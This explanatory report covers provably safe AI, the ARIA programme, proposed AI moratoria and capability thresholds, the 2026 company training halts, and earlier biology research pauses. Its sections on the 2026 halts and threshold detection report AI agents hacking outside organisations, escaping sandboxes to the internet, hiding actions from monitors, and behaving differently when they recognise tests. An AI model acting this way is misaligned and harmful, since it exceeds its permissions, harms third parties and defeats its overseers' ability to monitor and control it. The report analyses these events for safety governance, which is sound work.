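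In 2025, ARIA stopped the selection for the £18 million grant, which had a deadline of 1 October (ARIA, 2025), and put the money into the software tools instead. In an interview that November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial development would soon produce many of the abilities the grant would have paid for. He had also told colleagues that the agency would more likely than not choose none of the applicants.

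In 2026, ARIA made a further change, dropping its planned second call for applications to physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. It had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI in a safer form than a general chatbot. That plan relied on the hope that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA said recent progress had proved false. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director when he became an adviser, gives another reason in the programme's new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, dated May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

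By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams would work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacked the results. Dalrymple's suggestions included a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their data over the internet.

Some of this is good news for formal verification. ARIA dropped the machine-learning grant partly because it expected AI to become good at the work without the money, and it did not cut the programme's budget. But a verified firewall protects a power station from an AI system that someone else controls, or that nobody controls, without making that system safe. ARIA still hopes to verify AI controllers for physical equipment, but extending this work to guarantees for the most powerful systems depended on an international agreement that its director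 now considers less likely. The change therefore makes the programme less likely to deliver provably safe general AI in time, though probably more likely to deliver something useful.

### Proofs have become much cheaper

People wrote the seL4 proof by hand, but AI systems can now do much of this work. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, found that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone, though it still needed him as a "project manager".

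In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) went further with a set of security programs, including software for encrypting internet connections. AI agents wrote both the code and the material that a proof tool needs to check it. The tool confirmed 49,280 claims, such as that a program never reads past the end of a list. Philipp estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable verification by hand. The proofs show that selected parts of the code calculate the right result, but for most of it they show only that certain kinds of error can't occur while it runs, which is less than the seL4 team proved.

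Mathematicians have seen similar progress. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes how language models turned 39 sections of topology, the study of shapes and spaces, into 78,277 lines of checked proof in 19 working days. That is about two-fifths as long as the original seL4 proof of 2009, which is in the same proof language. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents produced a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proof has 13 million lines, 65 times as many as the seL4 proof.

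Line counts exaggerate the achievement a little. Mathematicians prefer short proofs, and they had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had an argument to follow. A mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. For AI safety, though, the ability to turn a known argument into a checked proof is very useful, because engineers often have a good informal reason to think a design is safe but lack the years it would take to write it out in full.

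Most of these reports come from people with an interest in the results, but that matters less than usual because anyone with the files can rerun the checker. Lean (2026) lists several independently written checkers for its proofs, so a mistake in one would probably be noticed.

### What cheaper proofs leave for people to do

Making proofs easier to produce improves the verifier much more than the specification or the world model. An AI system can make thousands of bad attempts at a proof without harm, because the checker rejects them. Developers can also train models on the checker's results. Dalrymple notes in the ARIA interview that it's much harder for a model to cheat on proofs than on ordinary software tests, since a proof has to cover every case, not just those tested.

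No checker can confirm that a specification captures what people want. Lean reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression program, and proved it correct. The theorem that Lean displays is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original file. This property is important, but a program that didn't compress anything would also have it. The new version also passed tests, which make such a failure very unlikely here. Still, the checker would have accepted a program that compressed nothing, and someone had to know that a compression program should make files smaller.

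Philipp encountered defects in the security software that the proof tool could not detect. These were found by comparing the software's output with known answers, connecting it to other programs, and having people review it.

Proof can help improve a specification once someone has thought of a property it should have. The seL4 team, for example, proved that their specification keeps one program's secrets from another. But Heiser says nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal.

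World models have a similar problem, since they depend on facts about the world. One ARIA team that wanted to model the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. AI can speed up this work by reading scientific papers, cleaning data and suggesting equations, as Dalrymple planned. But a proof won't reveal what the model leaves out, such as a warehouse that floods every spring.

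Suppose that proofs take up 80 percent of the work in a project, and the specification and world model take up the other 20 percent. If proofs needed only one-thirtieth as much work, the total would fall from 100 units to about 23, a little more than a fourfold reduction. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining work would be on the specification and world model, so eliminating the proof work entirely would only lower the total to 20.

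Ammann expects the same shift. She writes that as proving grows in scale, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to audit carefully. Part of ARIA's programme is meant to help them by showing unusual cases and hidden assumptions. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more hopeful that AI will make specifications easier to write, but it treats verifying projects with more than a million lines of code as a high-risk bet and suggests widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a safer one. AI-written first drafts would help, but a person would still have to read them and notice what is missing.

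### Estimates of success

Few of the people who work on guaranteed safe AI give a numerical estimate of its chances in their main publications. Dalrymple's 2024 plan comes closest, but its estimates are of time, not probability. Dalrymple used a simplified model of rival countries or companies deciding whether to restrict themselves to AI with safety guarantees. In the model, cooperation becomes rational when they expect the necessary research to take about 14 years or less. Dalrymple assumed that people at the time expected it to take about 30 years. After a successful ARIA programme, they would expect it to take 13 years, and the true figure would be 10.

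If those years start when the programme ends, provably safe AI would be ready between about 2037 and 2040. Barnett and Scher think that AI smarter than the smartest people might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, in which case provably safe AI would probably not be ready in time. Dalrymple's estimates also depended on the original programme succeeding, and ARIA has since cancelled part of it. Proofs have become easier to produce, which may have shortened the time needed, but Dalrymple has also said that AI capabilities are growing faster than he expected, so the deadline has probably moved closer too.

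Longterm Wiki estimates a 1 to 5 percent chance that provably safe design will be the dominant approach when AI transforms society. This estimate deserves little weight. The wiki bases it largely on how much smaller verified networks are than frontier models, a problem that a gatekeeper might avoid. Provably safe design could also succeed without becoming dominant, by making the most dangerous uses of AI safe while most developers continued to use something else.

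MIRI applied "very unlikely" to alignment research as a whole, not to proofs of safety in particular. Its judgment still suggests that a proof has a low probability, since proving general AI safe would be one of the most demanding ways for that research to succeed.

Provably safe design is much more likely to succeed for narrower goals. Verified kernels already exist, and verified firewalls and other security software may well become common within a few years. A provably safe general-purpose system more capable than people seems unlikely by around 2030, because nobody has yet written an adequate specification or world model for one, and faster proving does little to produce either. That judgment would be much less certain for a deadline several decades away.

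The speed of proving also depends on the AI progress that creates the danger. Better models write better proofs, but people may have less reason to trust the specifications and world models they help write. Ammann lists this among the programme's open questions. She says how much AI can help depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, and that ARIA is still assessing whether it should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

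## Moratoria and halts at capability thresholds

A provably safe general-purpose system is unlikely to exist by about 2030, so a halt that waited for one could last a long time. Much depends on five terms of the halt: what stops, what triggers the stop, who decides, what may continue, and what lifts the halt. When a town closes a beach, for example, swimming stops because a water sample contains too many bacteria. The health department decides, people may still walk on the sand, and the water reopens after two clean samples in a row. Proposals for halting AI are usually fairly clear about what should stop, but much less clear about who would decide that it may start again.

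### Proposals for a moratorium

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly, but did not call for a halt to other AI research. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not specify whether the pause should continue if the rules weren't ready after six months.

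The threshold "more powerful than GPT-4" is also hard to apply, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be before it is trained. A regulator could limit computing power instead, which is easier to measure beforehand. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less of it, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the limit during a long moratorium. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If the same held for language models, a fixed limit would, after three years, allow a model that would originally have needed 16 times the permitted amount.

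The same institute organised a *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories want to ban developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

One of these conditions could be met without the other. Scientists might agree that superintelligence was safe while voters who feared for their jobs still opposed it. Matthew Barnett warns that people who want a ban for other moral or economic reasons could take over a pause that its first supporters meant to be temporary. One can reply that a technology that would change everyone's life ought to have public consent. But if consent is required, safety research alone could never end the halt, however well it went.

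Barnett and Scher propose two steps. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work whenever they decide to. The halt would follow once there was political will for it. A government that doubts the case for a halt could still support the first step, because the ability to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low on this path, but the risk that the world locks in harmful values or a harmful regime as medium. These ratings are their own judgements of the plan they favour.

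Yudkowsky and Soares want the strictest moratorium. Yudkowsky had already called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, as Matthew Barnett notes. In their 2025 book, he and Soares suggest that nobody be allowed to have more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 unless an international authority monitors them. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods. This would address the decline in the computing power that models need, but it would also restrict what scientists may tell each other. They set no date for the ban to end.

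### Halts that start at a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was for a time the best-known promise to stop at a capability threshold. In the first version, from 2023, the company committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, weakened that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this exception may apply most of the time.

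OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. The 2025 version called for halting further development at Critical until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards for that level.

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first model at that level. Two days later, less than four weeks after the pause, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only a small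 group of testers gets the full abilities.

Both companies have since proposed thresholds for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law to do this. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements than cap computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay proposes no values for them. Developers would also have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work.

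OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, 30 November. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. UA.News points out that OpenAI does not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

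OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) said that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. OpenAI now says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Stopping it would still be difficult, because thresholds that bind only the careful companies would leave the others free to pass them.

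A threshold can also apply to risk instead of capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, lists a cap of 1 percent existential risk (the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) per company per month as one of its four options for pacing AI. If five companies stayed exactly at the cap and their risks were independent, the total risk over a year would be about 45 percent. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because a company whose true risk was 1 percent a month would have an 89 percent chance of getting through its first year without a catastrophe. A year without one would therefore be very weak evidence about the company's true risk.

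| Proposal | What stops | Trigger | Who decides | What may continue | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None; starts at once | Developers, or governments if they refuse | Other AI research | At least six months; shared safety rules |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | None; starts at once | Not stated | Other AI development | Scientific consensus and public support |
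| Barnett and Scher | Frontier development and deployment | Political will | Governments together | AI behind the frontier | Justified confidence that work can resume safely |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Unmonitored use of more than eight top chips; research on efficiency | None; starts at once | An international authority | Smaller or monitored uses | No date set |
| Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 | Training stronger models | Capability without the required safeguards | Anthropic | Work the safeguards cover | The required safeguards |
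| OpenAI's Critical level, 2025 version | Further development | Critical capability | OpenAI | Work on less capable models | Safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Amodei's proposed law | Training or deploying the model | Capability threshold | A qualified agency | Models below the threshold | Matching gains in safety and security |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Progress past the threshold | Each successive threshold | Not stated | Progress up to the threshold | Demonstrated safeguards |

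### The halts of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work twice, though no law required it. Security incidents led to the first three of these four halts.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The two-week pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

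On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. Staff discovered this by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, arranged for the evaluation group METR to review the incidents.

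In September, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a configuration error let a research model reach the internet. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, tightened restrictions on internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that takes more effort.

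OpenAI was a reasonable judge of whether its engineers had fixed the flaws they knew about, but it is less clear whether it was the right judge of when the remaining danger was low enough. It announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after resuming training. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reported weaknesses from a separate review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

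OpenAI also called off the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Training and release are separate decisions, so a company can hold back a finished model while it trains the next one.

Unlike the earlier halts, Anthropic's delay of its next model's pre-training did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei says Anthropic acted "proactively". The security improvements were mainly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others.

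The six-week delay probably means more lost progress than it sounds. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of progress would be equivalent to losing about twelve weeks a year ago. The actual loss is smaller because research on a smaller scale continues.

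It is also hard for outsiders to tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. An employee may expose an outright lie, but it would be harder to expose a company for presenting a real gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. Publishing the original schedule and the amount of unused computing power would answer the question better than relying on someone to come forward.

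Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would discover this. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would favour a pause that included everyone, which would largely remove the concern about authoritarian states but not his other two reasons. Without a test for when to stop, nobody outside the company could tell whether Anthropic was keeping Amodei's promise, even if it is sincere.

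### Detecting a threshold before a system crosses it

A threshold halt has to begin before the dangerous capability can do harm, and Astra shows why this is difficult. OpenAI already had the model when it said it could not rule out the Critical level, and it took another 25 days to confirm that the model had reached it. The framework could still affect Astra's release, but it could not prevent OpenAI from creating a model with those abilities. Acting before release may be early enough if the danger is that customers misuse the model, but it is too late if the danger is that the model escapes during training or testing.

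Developers can avoid overshooting a dangerous capability threshold by stopping at a warning line below it. Suppose danger begins at 100 points on some capability test. Models gain 5 points a month, the developer tests them every two months, and the tests can underestimate ability by up to 8 points. A model could gain 10 points between tests, so the warning line should be at 100 − 10 − 8 = 82. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the line has to move down to 72, unless the developer tests twice as often. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in a year suggests that warning lines set a year ago may now be too high.

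This example assumes that people know where danger begins and how much the tests miss, but in practice they know neither. They can lower the threshold further as a precaution, but then they will stop more harmless systems. If they lower it far enough, a threshold halt becomes much like a moratorium on all frontier models.

Tests can also miss a great deal when a model recognises them and behaves better. Models have also caused problems by mistaking reality for a test. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 continued to treat its environment as a simulation after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The model was also willing to take harmful actions to finish its task. A model that mistakes reality for a test may do things it otherwise wouldn't, and a developer who has never seen it make that mistake would not expect them.

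Testing a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous, because to find out whether a model can hack into a well-defended company, testers have to let it try to hack something. Several of the incidents in 2026 happened during such tests. Meta's Muse attacked another company after what Meta called a "misconfiguration" let it reach the internet, according to KTVU. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, guessing passwords in one case. Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Anthropic learned of its own model's intrusions from a review of past runs. If a developer can overlook a real attack during a test designed to measure hacking, it could also overlook subtler signs that a model has crossed a threshold.

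OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the main measure for shared thresholds, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout training, so they could see a model approaching a limit and stop training partway, which they could not do with a test that requires a finished model.

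UA.News reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently. The differences can be large. Suppose two models each give a passage a total probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰, so they predict it equally well. The first divides the passage into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 2^(300/100) = 8, while the second divides it into 150 pieces and has a perplexity of 2^(300/150) = 4. The second looks much better only because its pieces are smaller. Companies could fix this by agreeing on a common set of texts and measuring uncertainty per character.

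A more serious problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A perplexity limit could therefore miss the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August. The other evaluations would have to catch those gains, but they have the weaknesses that perplexity was supposed to avoid.

OpenAI's choice for the first threshold is more promising. Developers would need to show that people can monitor what a model is doing and would notice if something went wrong. Nobody would need to know at what level of ability a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, so a serious test of this kind might stop development quite soon, though much would depend on who set the pass mark.

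### Proof as a lifting condition

Matthew Barnett argues that a temporary halt would tend to become indefinite, especially if lifting it required proof of safety. Many people worry that an advanced AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination. If so, no amount of good behaviour would prove the system safe. Proving safety would require a breakthrough in understanding what happens inside AI models. He thinks that without one, developers would not meet the standard in six months, and he doubts they would in decades or perhaps even centuries.

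He adds that a halt could become harder to end the longer it lasted. Computer hardware would keep improving during the halt, and developers could use all the improvements at once when it ended. This compute overhang could make AI capabilities jump almost immediately, and a government that foresaw the jump might keep extending the halt to avoid it. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years and had no fixed end date. His estimate includes restrictions unrelated to proof of safety.

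Barnett's argument about proof assumes that developers must establish a system's intentions, but they may not have to if a verified gatekeeper checks its actions. Developers lack an adequate specification and world model, which still supports his conclusion for the next several years but gives little reason to think the wait would last centuries.

None of the main proposals for a moratorium demands a mathematical proof. The open letter's "beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard for criminal convictions, which rest on evidence, and "justified confidence" and "broad scientific consensus" also require less than proof. Supporters of a halt can therefore reply that Barnett attacks a condition they do not propose, but this only partly answers him. Barnett and Scher themselves expect that reaching justified confidence could take decades, so a demanding standard of evidence could keep a halt in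 place about as long as a demand for proof.

One reply in the same debate is that restrictions could be lasting as long as they apply only to systems that nobody has shown to be safe. Governments treat new medicines roughly this way, keeping each drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe enough. Some drugs never get there, but nobody calls this an indefinite pause on medicine. A similar rule for AI would allow a verified power grid controller while an unverified general-purpose system remained illegal. Lasting restrictions on some systems would then be compatible with rapid progress in others.

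The comparison with medicine is limited, because a drug doesn't behave differently when it is being tested, as an AI system might, and because many drugs pass their trials every year. If no general-purpose AI system could pass, the restriction would amount to a ban on the technology that developers most want to build. That would be the intended result if the systems were unsafe, but if they were safe and nobody could show it, people would lose the benefits of AI without any gain in safety.

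Barnett's reason for accepting less than proof has weakened since 2023, when he argued that the case for an AI catastrophe was abstract and had little connection with the behaviour of real systems. The systems that broke into other companies in 2026 acted against instructions in the real world, sometimes without their developers noticing, though developers regained control of them and no catastrophe resulted. Their behaviour is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence of safety, even if it does not show that developers should have to prove it.

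The company halts of 2026 had much weaker conditions. OpenAI decided within 11 days that it had met its condition, while Barnett and Scher think theirs could take decades to meet. Most of that difference arises because OpenAI was judging whether it had repaired its defences well enough to resume training its current models, whereas Barnett and Scher are asking whether the world can safely build systems much smarter than people. A series of thresholds could connect the two, requiring stronger evidence at each stage. It would have to include stages that a developer might fail, and someone other than the developer would have to decide whether it had passed.

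A halt also needs a rule for what happens if people cannot agree that its condition has been met. The halt can expire on a fixed date unless an authority renews it, or it can continue until an authority lifts it. This choice could decide the outcome, because at present it is very hard to show that a safe system is safe. If the authority could not agree on what to do, development would resume without good evidence of safety under the first rule, and would remain stopped under the second, possibly for decades.

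## Research halts that were meant to be temporary

Biologists have several times stopped part of their own work until they could do it safely or decide whether to do it at all. This section compares four of these halts. Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different organisms. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to children. Mirror-image bacteria, which nobody has made, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

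| Research | How long the halt lasted | Whom it bound | Safety work meanwhile | What ended it | Who broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 to June 1976 | Nobody by law in the US | Graded containment and weakened bacteria | Guidelines based on containment | Nobody known |
| Gain-of-function | October 2014 to December 2017; a new halt began in 2025 | Researchers with US federal money | A study of risks and benefits | A review procedure | Disputed |
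| Heritable genome editing | Since about 2015 | Researchers in about 70 countries by law, others by consensus | More precise editing tools | Still in force | He Jiankui, 2018 |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Since December 2024 | Researchers who agree with it, and since July 2026 those with US federal money | Early study of the danger | Still in force | Nobody known |

### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40 into the bacterium E. coli. SV40 is a monkey virus that can make human cells in a dish cancerous, and some strains of E. coli live in the human gut. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes how microbiologists who heard of the plan urged Berg to drop it, which he did early in 1972. But the techniques kept improving. By mid-1973 a team in California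 had used E. coli to copy frog DNA, and someone at a conference that June remarked that "now we can put together any DNAs we want to".

A year later Berg and ten other scientists published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria. They asked only for care with a third type, which put animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

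The halt was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Requiring only one of these made the condition much easier to meet, because biologists could work on containment without first settling how dangerous the new organisms were.

No American law enforced the pause. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. Peterson reports that one company sold its DNA-cutting enzymes with a printed notice forbidding their use in the deferred experiments. Britain was stricter. A technician in a London laboratory had caught smallpox the year before, and two people had died. The Medical Research Council in effect banned all the experiments mentioned in the letter.

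### How containment replaced the pause

In February 1975, 153 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the moratorium. Some didn't want to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the moratorium would become permanent. Others thought governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting stricter safety rules for riskier ones. This gave participants an alternative to allowing every experiment or banning them all.

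Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the method, which works as follows:

1. **Grade the experiment.** Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature carries minimal risk. Joining DNA from species that don't normally do so carries at least low risk. DNA from mammals and birds calls for moderate-risk precautions, because it is more likely to contain hidden viruses that can infect people.
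2. **Match the laboratory to the grade.** At minimal risk, people wear lab coats and don't eat at the bench. At low risk, they also stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. Moderate risk adds gloves and keeps the air pressure in the room below the pressure outside, so that air leaks in and not out. High risk adds air locks, showers and treatment of waste and exhaust air.
3. **Weaken the organism.** From moderate risk upwards, researchers use bacteria and DNA carriers that multiply poorly outside the laboratory. For high-risk work they must test these rigorously first.
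4. **Keep the worst experiments on hold.** These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.
5. **Revise the grades** as evidence comes in.

The third step was new. Peterson credits the idea to Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, who talked of "disarming" bacteria. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* credits the geneticist Roy Curtiss, who proposed a strain of E. coli that would quickly self-destruct outside the laboratory and volunteered to make it. His strain was called chi1776. Alexander, Alexander and Curtiss (1980), in *Bactericidal activity of human serum against Escherichia coli chi1776*, later found that human blood serum readily killed it, even when the serum came from people who were ill. They checked this because some laboratories were near hospitals, where patients catch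 infections easily.

Weakened bacteria and careful laboratories are much safer together than either is alone. The US guidelines of 1976 set three grades of biological containment, and for the middle grade no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory with the added DNA. Ten litres of dense culture contain roughly 10 trillion bacteria. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a million gets past the filters and gloves. With an ordinary strain, 10 million live bacteria would escape. With the weakened strain, the expected number of survivors is

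10¹³ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.1

so at most about one batch in ten would leave even a single survivor. This assumes that the bacteria that escape are no hardier than the rest. It also explains why the scientists at Asilomar worried about large volumes, since a culture a thousand times as big would leave about 100 survivors.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had to turn the Asilomar statement into usable rules. Its committee's first full draft, in the summer of 1975, looked weaker than what the conference had agreed. Forty-eight biologists signed a protest, and the committee tightened the draft in December. NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. They applied only to its staff and to holders of its grants or contracts. The government later announced that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if the developers had followed the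 guidelines. British rules had the force of law and covered companies too.

The pause is better counted as 23 months than as seven. After seven months, most participants at Asilomar agreed that work should go ahead with safeguards, but American scientists kept holding back while they waited for the guidelines.

### Why two years was enough

Half of the method already existed. The National Cancer Institute had three levels of precaution for laboratories that handled tumour viruses, and hospital laboratories had long experience with infectious material. Many of the molecular biologists had trained in chemistry and knew little about these practices, so part of the work was to learn from microbiologists.

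The weakened bacteria were also still useful to researchers, who wanted E. coli to copy pieces of DNA. E. coli can do that in a flask even if it would die in someone's gut. They could test the weakness quickly by growing billions of cells overnight and counting how many survived.

The field was also small, and most of it depended on public money. Peterson reports that some commentators think a similar process could work today only where an area is new, few scientists are affected and nobody has a commercial interest in it yet. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar as a precedent for AI but warns that commercial rivals rarely hold back.

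The biologists were also lucky, because the danger was smaller than they had feared. Workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the new organisms were very unlikely to become "super pathogens", and NIH moved many experiments into lower risk categories. According to National Library of Medicine records, Curtiss himself came to regard work with the standard laboratory strain of E. coli as harmless and asked for looser rules. Peterson says that no material escaped from laboratories after research resumed. This is weaker evidence for containment than it seems, since a few harmless bacteria could have got out unnoticed.

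### Gain-of-function research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

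The government said it would lift the pause once it had adopted a new policy on such research, a condition it could meet without making any experiment safer. It commissioned a long study of risks and benefits and took advice from an expert board. In December 2017 it ended the pause and introduced the P3CO framework, under which officials at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed the riskiest proposals before the department funded them.

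Critics thought this was far too little. The reviewers met in private, and it emerged in 2019 that they had approved more bird flu work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka without publishing their reasons. The procedure covered only department-funded research, and only a handful of projects ever went through it. Some virologists complained instead that the pause had covered too much, including work on vaccines and on animals used to study MERS. Officials exempted several of these projects before the pause ended.

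A review like this mostly decides which experiments go ahead, whereas containment makes a given experiment less likely to hurt people. An altered flu virus that escapes is equally dangerous whether or not a committee approved the work. Reviewers can make an experiment safer, but only by requiring extra precautions.

The three-year pause produced no equivalent of chi1776, mainly because the dangerous ability was what the researchers wanted to study. A bacterium used to copy DNA doesn't need to survive in the gut, but a virus that can't spread is of no use to someone studying which mutations help it spread. The problem may still have been partly solvable. In 2013, before the pause began, researchers in the United States built a flu virus that could spread between ferrets but contained a short sequence that should make human lung cells shut it down. P3CO did not require anyone to use this method,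 which would not have suited every experiment.

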